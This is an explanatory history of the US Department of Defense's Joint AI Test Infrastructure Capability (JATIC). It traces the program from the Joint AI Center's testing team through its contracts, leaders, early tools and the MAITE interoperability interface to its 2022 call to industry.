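# Origins of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office

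## What AI testing work did the Joint AI Center do before JATIC?

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a US Department of Defense program that develops software for testing artificial intelligence models. It belongs to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* describes JATIC's product as "a suite of interoperable software tools". The name appears in public in 2022, but some of the work behind it began earlier in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the CDAO absorbed that year.

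Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memorandum of June 27, 2018. The center reported to the department's chief information officer. Its main goal, according to the memorandum as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), was "accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities" and spreading their effect across the department. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that the military services kept authority over AI projects under $15 million, while the JAIC was to establish common standards, tools, shared data and "reusable technology." Common tools were therefore part of the center's job from the start, though nothing in that language is specific to testing. According to its own list of milestones, the JAIC (2020) got its first director in January 2019, received full funding that March and delivered its first products that summer.

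### Why a trained model is hard to test

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the defense practice of measuring how a system performs and judging whether it is fit for its intended use. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and it informs their decisions and those of the officials who buy it. In operational testing, as the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines it, the system performs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. The same paper describes three narrower kinds of testing for AI. Model testing, which is what JATIC is for, examines the trained model and its data. Systems integration testing checks whether the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system. Human-systems testing checks whether the result helps people understand a situation, make decisions and carry out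 their missions. The JAIC worked on all three, as well as on operational testing.

Testers of a vehicle or a radio start from a design that engineers wrote down and can explain. They measure performance at chosen points within a known range of temperatures, distances or terrain, and infer the performance between those points. Machine learning disrupts this procedure because nobody writes the design of a model's behavior. Developers show the model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it learns its own procedure, which is stored in numerical parameters. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of these parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning that a tester could inspect. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contrasts machine learning with older AI that follows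 rules written by people, which it describes as "just software" from a tester's point of view.

Testers also cannot try every case. A model that looks for trucks in aerial video may encounter any combination of light, weather, angle, paint and partial cover, and a small change in the input can change its output, so a correct result in one case is weak evidence about the next. Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's test chief, told an audience of systems engineers in October 2021 that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system will operate, and that generalizing from their results is "difficult to impossible" (Pinelis, 2021, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*). The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) attributes part of the difficulty to data. Scores from a model's development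 data apply to operations only if those data represent the conditions of use. Data on rare events are hard to collect, and data on events that have not happened yet can come only from simulation.

A model's performance can fall when conditions in the field drift away from its training data, so developers retrain it on what they have newly observed. Someone has to evaluate each new version before it goes back into use, and the National Academies committee expects this cycle to continue for as long as the model is in service. A retrained model may behave nothing like its predecessor, whereas a radio stays the same unless someone modifies it, so being able to repeat a test quickly and in the same way matters much more for AI models than for most hardware.

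### The testing team and its first software

The JAIC gave this work to its Test, Evaluation, and Assessment team, which Pinelis joined in January 2020 as the center's first test chief, according to ExecutiveGov. In a May 2020 profile, the JAIC said the team's purpose was to help the department assess AI systems rigorously and objectively, under operational conditions and against realistic threats, so that soldiers could trust the systems and commanders would know the risks. The team also set testing requirements for safe and ethical development. It worked with the JAIC's six "mission initiatives", which built the center's AI products, and performed algorithm, system and operational testing on every product.

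The profile describes the team's recent purchase of a test harness, which bears directly on JATIC. The harness is software that feeds test data to a model, records the outputs and computes scores in a repeatable way. The Joint Logistics mission initiative used it first, to run vendors' models on representative test data and measure their accuracy, among other things. The results supported recommendations about which models to field. The JAIC planned to extend the harness to its other initiatives and eventually to testers across the department.

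The harness ran on the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's cloud platform for AI development. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the center's director (not the deputy secretary with the same surname), had announced the platform in 2019. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s JAIC on the hunt for technology, technical experts* quoted him the following year describing it as a shared place where engineers could "rapidly develop, evaluate, test and deploy" AI. The JAIC awarded a contract for the platform's initial capabilities in August 2020. Breaking Defense's *JAIC’s AI Development Platform ‘Up And Running’* (2021) reported that Shanahan's successor, Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, said in March 2021 that the platform had reached initial operating capability. At that point it could host data and algorithms and offered some introductory data science tools. Some earlier form of it must have been running in the spring of 2020,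 since the logistics harness was on it, and the JAIC said it was using the harness partly to learn how to upload, store and update test software there.

On April 13, 2020, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing, posted a request for information on the JAIC's behalf. Such a request asks companies what they could supply without committing the government to buy anything. Nelson (2020) reported that the center wanted ways to assess machine learning systems, including neural networks, in support of the planned Joint Common Foundation. It also invited demonstrations of "containerized cloud-based testing platforms", which package test software with everything it needs to run so that it can move between computing environments. Crowell &amp; Moring's *DoD’s Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Seeks Tools to Test Artificial Intelligence* (2020) confirms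 that the request covered testing services as well as tools. Responses were due on May 12.

The full request, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *JAIC posts RFI*, is more ambitious than the news reports suggest. The JAIC made its test team responsible for "developing DoD wide AI T&E processes, tools, and standards" and said the team would "develop and host AI test harnesses on the JCF" (the Joint Common Foundation) for the wider defense community. This is the earliest known document in which the JAIC asked specifically for common test software, more than two years before the name JATIC appears. At a government technology event that August, Pinelis said her team evaluated every JAIC product and would then "productize the knowledge that we develop" and share it with the rest of the department (MeriTalk, 2020). She also credited the General Services Administration, the government's central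 purchasing agency, with helping her team automate its testing and make it repeatable.

### The purchase agreement of 2021 and 2022

By early 2021 the JAIC was shifting from building its own AI products to preparing other defense organizations to adopt AI, a change officials called "JAIC 2.0". The small team that tested the center's own products could not do the testing for all of those organizations, so the JAIC sought a contract that those organizations could use themselves. On February 11, 2021, the Army's contracting office at Rock Island, Illinois, asked for proposals on the JAIC's behalf. SAM Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021) reproduces the notice, which offers the services to the JAIC, the Department of Defense "and the entire U.S. Government". The contract's ceiling was above $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC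 Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. In the same article, Pinelis said a ready contract was a way to connect companies that had the technology with troops who needed it.

Edwards (2021) reported that the JAIC expected to award 15 to 25 agreements that July. It received far more proposals than it could evaluate by then. In September the contracting office postponed the award to late November because of the number of proposals, according to a notice that SAM Daily (2021) republished. In November it postponed the award again, to December, according to HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). The ordering period opened on January 27, 2022. In February the JAIC announced agreements with 79 vendors, 35 large businesses and 44 small ones, more than three times the top of the range it had expected.

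A blanket purchase agreement is a standing contract that lets government offices order from a list of vendors without starting a full competition. The government buys nothing until an office places an order. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022), dated July, describes the process after the new office had taken over the agreement. An office that needed testing wrote a description of the work and an estimate of its cost. If the office was outside the CDAO, the CDAO's acquisition staff first checked that the work fell within the agreement's scope, normally within four or five business days. A contracting officer then sent the request to all the vendors, with a suggested ten days to reply, and chose a winner on lowest price or best value. Any defense or other federal agency could order, as could support contractors acting for a government customer.

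There was no fee, but the customer paid for its own order, up to $15 million at a time. The total ceiling of $249,548,124 was therefore a cap on what all customers together could spend over five years, and it should not be read as a budget that the JAIC had for testing. (Before the award, Inside Defense had reported an expected term of four years. The guide has a five-year ordering period.)

In her October 2021 talk, Pinelis listed fifteen categories of service under the agreement. They included testing of algorithms, whole systems and systems in operations, along with checks on whether users accept a system and can work with it. Vendors could also attack a model to find inputs that fool it (adversarial testing), or look for behavior that emerges only when parts of a system interact. Other categories covered data sets, test plans, analysis of model outputs and the development of test harnesses.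 The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a later one-page summary, omits adversarial testing, emergent behavior and simulation. It is unclear whether the office dropped those categories or only shortened the list.

### Testing services and common software

A testing service gives an office findings about its own model, while common software can be used by other offices on other models if the government has the rights to share it and it works on their computers. The two can be hard to tell apart in a contract because vendors bring their own software to testing jobs. Noblis' *Test & Evaluation (T&E) for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* describes one team under the agreement, which combined the nonprofit Noblis with the companies Calypso AI and i3 and offered to check whether a customer's model met its requirements. The offer included a commercial product that assesses a model's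 exposure to hacking and corrupted data, so a customer could receive a sound assessment but no tool that other offices could use.

The JAIC's February 2021 work statement, as quoted by Inside Defense, covered both "the development of new AI tools and services" and the use of tools to test models. Edwards reported that contractors were to make their tools work with the Joint Common Foundation. The JAIC also supplied a guide to intellectual property terms to help defense offices write their project requirements. But each office that placed an order decided what the order was for. The 79 vendors could do a great deal of testing for separate customers without producing a common set of tools, and the agreement by itself did not make anyone responsible for assembling one.

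In her October 2021 talk, Pinelis divided the department's work on AI testing into research, written frameworks for testers, and "resources", which covered test beds, data infrastructure and automated analysis. She named six resources, listing the purchase agreement separately from a test harness that the JAIC was working on with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Air Force and Army laboratories, and the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The other four were a test data capability, a "T&E Factory", a project on testing autonomous systems, and a Johns Hopkins item identified only as RAPT. According to her slides, the JAIC and the Pentagon's operational test office were also writing a roadmap for investment in "infrastructure, data tools, and other common solutions".

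The name JATIC does not appear on those slides or in any known JAIC document. Its earliest known use is in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a CDAO presentation of August 11, 2022, by Jon Elliott, then the new office's test chief. Under the heading of JATIC resources, Elliott (2022) listed the same six items that Pinelis had named nine months before. The most likely explanation is that the CDAO renamed a collection of projects that the JAIC had already gathered, though neither Pinelis nor Elliott states this in the presentations. The six items include the purchase agreement, so in August 2022 the name still covered a way of hiring testers as well as the software that JATIC now develops.

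## How did JATIC take shape in the new office, and who led it?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the position of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in a December 8, 2021 memorandum. The officer would report directly to the deputy secretary and lead an office that succeeded the JAIC. (The abbreviation CDAO refers to both the officer and the office.) Hicks opened the office on February 1, 2022 with a second memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), and temporarily put John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, in charge.

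The CDAO absorbed the JAIC and three other bodies: the Defense Digital Service, which solves urgent technical problems for the department; the Office of Advancing Analytics, which ran a data platform called Advana; and the staff of the chief data officer. Hicks gave the CDAO control of their people and money, along with their existing powers, including the JAIC's authority to make its own purchases, which the department had granted in August 2021.

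At first the JAIC seemed likely to survive as a separate organization with its own leader under the new official, but by May 2022 the department had decided against this. According to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist* (2022), the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the Advana office would stop being independent bodies on June 1, when the CDAO reached full operation. Officials expected the employees to stay but planned to spread them across the new structure.

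### The testers and their budget

The JAIC's testers appear to have stayed together. The JAIC's September 2021 organization chart (JAIC 2021) shows units for responsible AI (the department's term for making AI follow its ethical principles) and for test and evaluation near the director, outside the center's four directorates. The CDAO kept a similar arrangement. At a hearing on May 18, 2022, Sherman listed five deputies, for acquisition, policy, enterprise capability, warfighting support and digital services, and then mentioned a separate unit under Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's first test chief (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

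Sherman described that unit as working only on responsible AI, which was probably shorthand. In his August 2022 briefing, Elliott divided the CDAO's "AI Assurance" work into responsible AI and test and evaluation. GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022) identifies Pinelis as chief of the AI Assurance Directorate and Diane Staheli as chief of responsible AI. Pinelis therefore supervised both fields.

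It is unclear how many testers made the move. Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy, told the House committee that the whole office had about 250 people, more than half with some technical background. Elliott said that the department had always been short of test experts and that people who also knew AI were even harder to find, Harper reported in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*.

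The budget record confirms the transfer but contains much less information about testing. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022) list $128.2 million for the JAIC's research and development in fiscal 2021, $148.4 million in fiscal 2022, and nothing for 2023 through 2027. The agency attributed the drop to the JAIC's transition to the CDAO. These figures cover only the research funds held by one agency, not the JAIC's whole budget. They are also a poor guide to the center's growth, because the previous year's budget had put the 2022 figure at $10.0 million and the agency did not explain the increase in detail.

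This budget line also doesn't show what the JAIC spent on testing. The agency's description of the JAIC's work includes "model/algorithm test and assessment capabilities", but the cost table puts all the money in a single category, product development. The plans for 2022 list the center's products for information warfare, disaster relief, combat operations, health and business offices, but don't include common test software.

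The CDAO had its own research budget line from fiscal 2023. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page on a site that compiles federal budget data, lists $278.3 million for that year and a request of $615.2 million for 2024. The line paid for Advana and other work that had never belonged to the JAIC, so the difference from the old JAIC line is not evidence of growth in AI testing. The 2024 summary mentions high-performance computing for AI testing and tools to assess AI performance continuously, but it does not name JATIC.

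In *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, Martin (2025) listed four kinds of planned JATIC work: department-wide tools for testing models, research on attacks against AI, "model cards" that record what a model is and which data it used, and collections of defense data. Martin expanded the acronym incorrectly as "Joint Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Center" and gave no amount for the program. The article's figure of $139.9 million for the CDAO cannot be the office's full budget, since HigherGov lists a 2025 request of $371.8 million for the research line alone. MITRE's description of the JATIC tools confirms that the CDAO's test directorate had funding to develop them, but no public figure for that funding has turned up.

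### The briefing of August 2022

Elliott presented JATIC on August 11, 2022, about ten weeks after the JAIC ceased to exist. The slides set out a "vision" of JATIC as an interoperable set of software for rigorously testing AI models and algorithms. Interoperable software can pass models, data and results between tools without someone rewriting the connections each time. JATIC would also support many model designs and many of the computing environments in which the department runs them, and it would cover a wide range of military tasks.

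The next slide gives a broader list of JATIC's contents, the same six resources that Pinelis had named in October 2021, including test harnesses, the testing purchase agreement and the "T&E Factory". The purchase agreement has the best-documented link to the JAIC. Its ordering period opened five days before the CDAO did, and in May 2022 Palmieri told the House committee that it was one of five contract vehicles the JAIC had created. The evidence that JATIC inherited the other five resources from the JAIC is mainly that their names match.

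The T&E Factory fits an all-software vision much better than a contract for hiring testers does. According to Elliott's slides, the Factory concentrated on testing algorithms. Its functions included measuring performance, reliability, speed and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. (If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 detections, about 90 of them should be correct.) Other functions altered the test data to see how a model coped, attacked the model deliberately, explained its outputs, scanned it for security flaws, and looked for bias in data sets and errors in their labels. These functions closely match the software that JATIC went on to develop, so it seems likely that the program grew mostly out of the Factory and that the purchase agreement continued as a separate service.

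JATIC was still at an early stage. One slide showed a timeline of the department's AI testing, from "boutique solutions" five years earlier to department-wide use two years ahead, or about 2024. Another listed the CDAO's priorities for 2022, which included a responsible AI "ecosystem" and an expanded data repository but no test software. Elliott ended by asking the audience how their programs tested AI, which metrics the department should use, and whether the tools in the briefing were useful to them. These questions suggest that JATIC's requirements were not yet settled. The CDAO put out a call to industry that November.

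### Four existing tools

Elliott's slides label four pieces of software as current capabilities of the T&E Factory. Two came from research programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious early-stage technology for the military.

Armory, which came out of a DARPA program called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), measures how well a model withstands adversarial attacks. An attacker might, for example, compute a pattern that is invisible to a person but causes a detector to miss a truck. A tester uses Armory to run known attacks against a model and record how far its performance falls. The tester can then add a defense and measure how much of the loss it prevents. The software handled images, video, audio and combinations of them. Elliott named the company Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research as collaborators.

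The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) came from DARPA's program on explainable AI, whose participants included several universities, the research institute SRI and Raytheon BBN. Its main technique is visual saliency, which produces a map of the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. A tester can make such a map by covering small areas of the image in turn and recording how much the output changes. This does not require access to the model's parameters, so it also works on a vendor's closed model. If the map showed that a model recognizes a vehicle mostly by the road beneath it, the tester would have reason to doubt the model's accuracy off-road, even if its overall score were good.

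Themis, by contrast, is a test harness that the company MORSE Corp developed to support the CDAO's testing. Testers had used it on models that detect objects in video or divide an image into regions. Vendors could submit a model in a standard format, which the harness would run and score without exposing the model's inner workings. The software came in containers, like the testing platforms that the JAIC had asked to see in 2020. Since the CDAO was only six months old, MORSE may well have begun this work for the JAIC. But nothing found so far connects Themis to the harness that the JAIC bought for its logistics initiative in 2020.

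The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed VORTEX, a platform for evaluating models on streaming video and analyzing the data. The platform had already supported tests for several defense programs. Analysts could write their own steps in a programming notebook and add other software, such as a saliency tool, to the process. VORTEX was the easiest of the four for other defense offices to obtain, because the department's shared repositories of approved software already included it.

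These tools overlapped. Themis and VORTEX could both test video models, though Themis seems better suited to comparing vendors' submissions and VORTEX to custom analysis. The slides contain no example of all four working together, so interoperability was still a goal. Later evidence indicates that the DARPA research fed into JATIC. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* lists XAITK among the software company's contributions to the program, and Martin's budget summary describes JATIC's work on attacks as building on GARD. No comparable evidence has turned up for Themis or VORTEX, which the CDAO may have replaced or kept using outside JATIC.

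### Pinelis, Elliott and Jin

Pinelis is a statistician who spent much of her career in operational testing. In an earlier job, she led the design and analysis of a Marine Corps study on integrating women into combat roles. According to *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, a biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, she then became director of test and evaluation for Project Maven, a Pentagon forerunner to the JAIC. Her team there tested models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and language processing, developed metrics for them and recommended which ones to field. According to Executive Gov, she worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory in those years. The laboratory built VORTEX, but there is no evidence that Pinelis was involved.

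She then moved to the JAIC as test chief. Her undated AIAA biography gives her a later title there, Chief of AI Assurance, with responsibility for both testing and responsible AI. Pinelis therefore oversaw both fields before the JAIC was dissolved, and she took essentially the same job into the CDAO.

Her promotion left the post of test chief open. *Jonathan Elliott Appointed JAIC Chief of Test & Evaluation* (Hoffman, 2022) reported on May 12 that Elliott had announced the appointment the day before. Elliott expected to be responsible for "building enterprise tools" and for shaping good practice in AI testing. The JAIC had less than three weeks left, so this was in effect a job in the CDAO. Elliott is the earliest known named official to take responsibility for department-wide test software in the year that JATIC appeared.

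Elliott had been helping set up the JAIC since 2019 while working at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, according to a speaker biography from the same month by the defense trade association NDIA. Before that, he was chief engineer for autonomy and AI test technology at the Test Resource Management Center, one of the partners in the harness project that Pinelis described in October 2021. He also helped design the AI testing framework that the JAIC adopted. His career is good evidence of continuity between the JAIC's testing work and JATIC, probably better evidence than the budget.

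He later led the wider unit as Director of Assurance and Assessment, then became director of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which gives troops experimental access to the most advanced commercial AI, according to CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*. Potomac Officers Club's *Jonathan Elliott* lists the Cell job as a former role too. None of the biographies gives a date for his promotion to lead the unit, and it is unclear whether he directly succeeded Pinelis. In February 2024 the CDAO divided its assurance work into best practices, the development of assurance capabilities, and assessments of particular programs.

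David Jin also led this part of the office. CDAO's *David Jin* describes him as a former head of the "AI Assessment and Assurance" division, where he developed tools for testing and continuously monitoring AI, some of them for generative AI. He then managed the launch of GenAI.mil and later became an acting deputy chief of the CDAO. Jin probably followed Elliott, given the similar names of their units, but his biography does not give dates for the post. He has no known connection with the decisions of 2022.

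All three supervised the organization that developed JATIC, but no source found so far names a manager of the program itself for 2022 or any later year. *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program* (Elliot and Mehmood, 2024), a conference presentation from June 2024, comes closest to identifying one. Its first author is Elliott, spelled "Elliot" there. The co-author, Asif Mehmood, may have run the program from day to day, but the published abstract gives no job titles.

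## Why did officials want shared test software?

The CDAO made its fullest public case for JATIC in a February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. The briefing begins with evidence of demand, quoting a survey of defense programs that found "widespread interest" in test infrastructure for the whole department. Although programs were already spending their own money on testing, the survey found "a consistent desire across survey programs for DoD enterprise support", meaning support provided centrally by the department.

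The finding about programs with their own test resources matters most, because an office that already has tools would seem to have little need for shared ones. The evidence is still weak, since the briefing omits the survey's author, date, questions and number of programs. An office can also say it would like central support without committing to anything, particularly if someone else will pay, and the CDAO had an interest in finding demand for more of what it supplied.

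No public copy of the survey report has turned up. The agenda of an August 2023 workshop lists a study of testing gaps by the CDAO and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon. The study may be the report that the CDAO quoted six months later, since the subject and timing fit, but no document found so far connects the two.

### Testers, tools and realistic conditions

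The briefing lists three problems for JATIC to address: the department's testers lack experience with AI, tools are hard to scale across its many computing environments and missions, and few tools exist for operationally realistic conditions.

The JAIC was already short of testers in May 2020, when it was trying to hire more. Elliott faced the same shortage in 2022 and, Harper reported, wanted training to go in both directions. People from the AI industry had to learn how the department tests, and experienced military testers had to learn how neural networks reach their outputs. Elliott's example of a habit to unlearn was driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track to establish its reliability. That works for a truck because its parts wear out with distance, but a model tends to fail on inputs unlike its training data, which more laps of the same track would not provide.

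Training takes years, so the CDAO also tried to make better use of the experts it had. Its fact sheet on responsible AI (CDAO, 2022) described guidance and tools that would let ordinary staff draft a defensible evaluation plan, freeing specialists to review plans from many programs. Under a similar target in the 2024 briefing, testers without AI expertise should be able to reach "an ~80-90% solution" by themselves. The department later defined a separate job for this work. According to DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, the job's duties include choosing ways to measure AI risks and writing procedures for testing machine learning code.

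Software can take over only part of an expert's job. A novice can run a library that calculates how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but still has to know whether the result is good enough for the mission. JATIC's developers seem to have had users with very different levels of skill in mind. Kitware, one of the program's contractors, was building "low-code" versions of its tools, which need little programming. A CDAO demonstration that Payne (2025) filmed in April 2024 shows a junior test engineer and an advanced AI developer each testing models on the VisDrone data set.

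Tools were hard to scale because of how the department paid for them. Kitware described a fragmented field in which each program developed its own software, with little assurance that it was mature or would work with other programs' tools. Kitware earns money from the solution, but Elliott's 2022 briefing described the department's earlier efforts in much the same way. A program office pays for tests of its own system and gains nothing by making the software usable elsewhere. Researchers develop new methods but usually have no reason to maintain the code for years afterwards.

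The CDAO placed JATIC between these two groups, under the heading "Bridging the gap". The program would make existing research software mature and usable enough for program offices, which the CDAO described as eager to use AI but lacking expertise and central investment. IBM, for example, already had an open-source toolbox for attacking and defending models. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a conference presentation, IBM worked with JATIC on an extension called HEART, which focuses on defense uses such as drones and surveillance and follows common standards so that testers can combine it with other kinds of evaluation.

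A model that scores well on clean pictures may do badly on the images a military camera records. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which grew out of research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, alters test images to imitate the effects of particular sensors. A tester can then measure how far a model's score falls without flying a new mission for every condition. The results depend on how accurate the simulation is, and the method can't reveal failures under conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

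### The National Academies and the Air Force

The best independent support for the CDAO's case is a 2023 National Academies study requested by the Air Force. The study's central finding, according to Federal News Network, was that the service did not have the processes or infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigor it demanded for other weapons. The Air Force's facilities and procedures suited physical systems, which testers examine at set points before handing them to operators. May Casterline, a co-chair of the committee and a data scientist at Nvidia, said AI needed a test infrastructure that could keep up with constant retraining, but the existing approach was "much more serial". The committee warned that unless the Air Force modernized that infrastructure faster, including how it handled test data, it would struggle to assess AI at the necessary scale.

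Casterline said that industry has already solved many of the technical problems and that the department can use industry practices as part of a blueprint. Carmakers, for example, use data from the road to continuously test and improve their systems. But companies can usually send their data to a central cloud, while military systems may collect data where uploading is difficult, on equipment with severe limits on size, weight and power, and under strict security rules. The department also needs simulations of rare events and unusual physical effects, which Casterline said it would not get from commercial developers. These are reasons for the department to invest in testing, but not necessarily for one office to do it for everybody.

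The study came out in September 2023, more than a year after JATIC's first known appearance, so it cannot have been a reason for starting the program. It covered one military department, although the committee thought the difficulties were common across federal agencies. Software was a small part of the committee's remedy. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023) summarized recommendations for investment in governance, staff, research and experiments as well as digital infrastructure and testing. The committee also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes, a problem that tools from JATIC could not solve. It wanted a general or senior civilian to take charge of AI testing.

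### How the common interface works

JATIC's main products are Python libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions that a tester can call from a program. Most AI developers program in Python, but libraries from different developers rarely work together. For example, one detector may report the objects it finds as a list and another as a table, and a scoring tool written for the list will fail on the table until someone writes code to convert between the two formats.

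JATIC's answer is a shared set of definitions called MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five kinds of component and what each must accept and return:

- A dataset supplies single items, each with an input such as an image, the correct answer and some descriptive information.
- A data loader delivers those items in batches.
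- An augmentation takes a batch, changes it and passes it on.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns its predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers and computes a score.

To test a detector's resistance to blur, an engineer would run it on a dataset and score the output with a metric, then repeat the run with a blurring augmentation applied to the images and compare the two scores. The engineer could swap in a competitor's detector without changing anything else. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* documents adapters that make the toolkit's image changes usable as MAITE augmentations for image classification and object detection.

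A common interface reduces the number of connectors programmers must write. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the department has four test tools and models in five formats. Connecting every tool directly to every format takes 5 × 4 = 20 connectors, while connecting each tool and each format once to a common interface takes 5 + 4 = 9. Adding a sixth format would take four more connectors without the interface and one with it.

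The arithmetic also helps to explain why a central office would build the interface when separate programs had not. A program with two model formats and one tool needs two direct connectors, and a common interface would raise the number to three. The saving appears only when someone adds up the needs of many programs. (Counting connectors does leave out the work of designing the interface, and a careless change to it could break all nine connectors at once.)

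A component, such as a model, is compatible if it has the functions that MAITE specifies, with the right types of input and output, regardless of who wrote it or what other code it uses. Developers can check this with a program called a type checker before they run any test. The type checker does not check whether the values mean what they should. For instance, a detector might give the center of each object when the metric requires a corner. Both are numbers, so the code could pass the check and the score would be wrong. MAITE's documentation explains what the values should mean, but developers have to read and follow it.

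MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that there is still no standard for assembling the components into a complete test procedure, and so no central way to record what a tester did. The interface makes a test easier to repeat but doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat it. Two offices could use the same compatible parts, arrange them differently and produce scores that aren't comparable.

### Existing platforms and RAVEN

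Many AI teams use an MLOps platform, which manages a model from training through deployment. The CDAO gave Databricks and SageMaker as examples and designed the JATIC libraries to run inside such systems. The platform could then run a test plan automatically and store the results with the model version that produced them. A dashboard could compare many models on the same cases. Test results might also expose mistakes in the data, since a human label should be rechecked if a good model repeatedly disagrees with it. This integration is the part of JATIC that most directly addresses the retraining problem Casterline described, because a team that retrains its model every week can't wait for a separate organization to set up each test.

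For offices without a platform, the CDAO offered RAVEN, a collection of open-source programs it had assembled for AI testing. RAVEN provides storage, a record of models and experiments, a place to write code, dashboards, and software that schedules test steps and divides the work among several graphics processors. An office can install it on a commercial cloud, its own servers, a supercomputer or a single local machine. Scripts handle the installation, which should make it quicker and more consistent than installing by hand. RAVEN therefore does more than the libraries alone could to make tools easier to move between environments. An office would still need people to run it and data to put in it.

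### Fit with the mission

Shared tools tend to use measurements that apply to many systems, and these may not be the ones a commander cares about. *Future State of TE of AI*, a MITRE briefing (Pomales, 2022), says that statistical measures are useful but "don't address how AI enables the mission". Suppose two detectors each find 90% of the vehicles in a set of images. One misses vehicles at random, while the other misses most of the missile launchers, which are rare. The second detector is close to useless for a unit hunting launchers, even though its overall score is the same.

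The CDAO's staff knew this. They had learned from helping programs with their tests that "Your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system", and that testers must keep revising them. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a guide for defense organizations, tells them to ask whether their metrics suit both the task and the operational context. JATIC also covered only model testing and left the complete system to later stages. Within that limit, MAITE lets an office write its own metric, such as a separate score for launchers, and use it with everyone else's tools.

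This is a good answer to the software problem, but someone still has to work out which metric the mission needs, and that takes the combination of AI and operational knowledge that the department was short of. Speakers repeatedly told the National Academies committee that test requirements should reflect operators' needs, but admitted that comprehensive requirements were difficult to define. A shared metric is also of little help to an office with no images of launchers. Pomales called the shortage of training data a critical gap that restricts robust evaluation.

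### Availability and use

Offices may also ignore tools that are available to them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a growing supply of software for testing AI and concludes that the main challenge is "cultural and procedural, not a lack of tools". The paper favors requiring a safety report before any AI component goes into service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department has no standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. JATIC can make testing cheaper, but it can't make program managers run tests or delay systems that fail them.

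Other test organizations also kept developing their own tools. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) designed an AI test harness for the Pentagon's operational test office, partly to inform that office's policy and to teach testers. The design included a framework for testing large language models, which lay outside JATIC's initial scope, so the harness did not necessarily duplicate JATIC. Its development still suggests that one common program had not met every office's needs.

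At the 2024 briefing, the CDAO offered its current tools to anyone with an email address from the military, the government or an affiliated research center. It also asked for partners who would describe their requirements and report back on what they tried. This was a sensible way to avoid building software nobody wanted, but it suggests that the program was still looking for users about eighteen months after Elliott had asked an audience whether the tools were valuable to them. Kitware's account of the next phase of its work still lists wider adoption across the department as a goal.

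No public figures have turned up for how many programs use JATIC, how many tests they have run with it or what it has saved them. The military's earlier use of Themis and VORTEX is evidence only of demand for test software in general. Download counts would be a poor measure of the department's use of JATIC, because much of the software is open source and people outside the department can download it too. The program has at least lasted, since the CDAO still listed JATIC first among its testing resources in July 2026.

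## Why did JATIC begin with computer vision, and how was it announced?

The CDAO's test directorate announced JATIC to companies on November 21, 2022, in a "call to industry" that stayed open until January 3, 2023. Intelligence Community News reprinted the call in *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* (2022), but the office's own page for it has not been found. The directorate wanted to select vendors to develop JATIC prototypes in fiscal 2023, which ended less than nine months after the call closed. It planned to turn successful prototypes into finished products.

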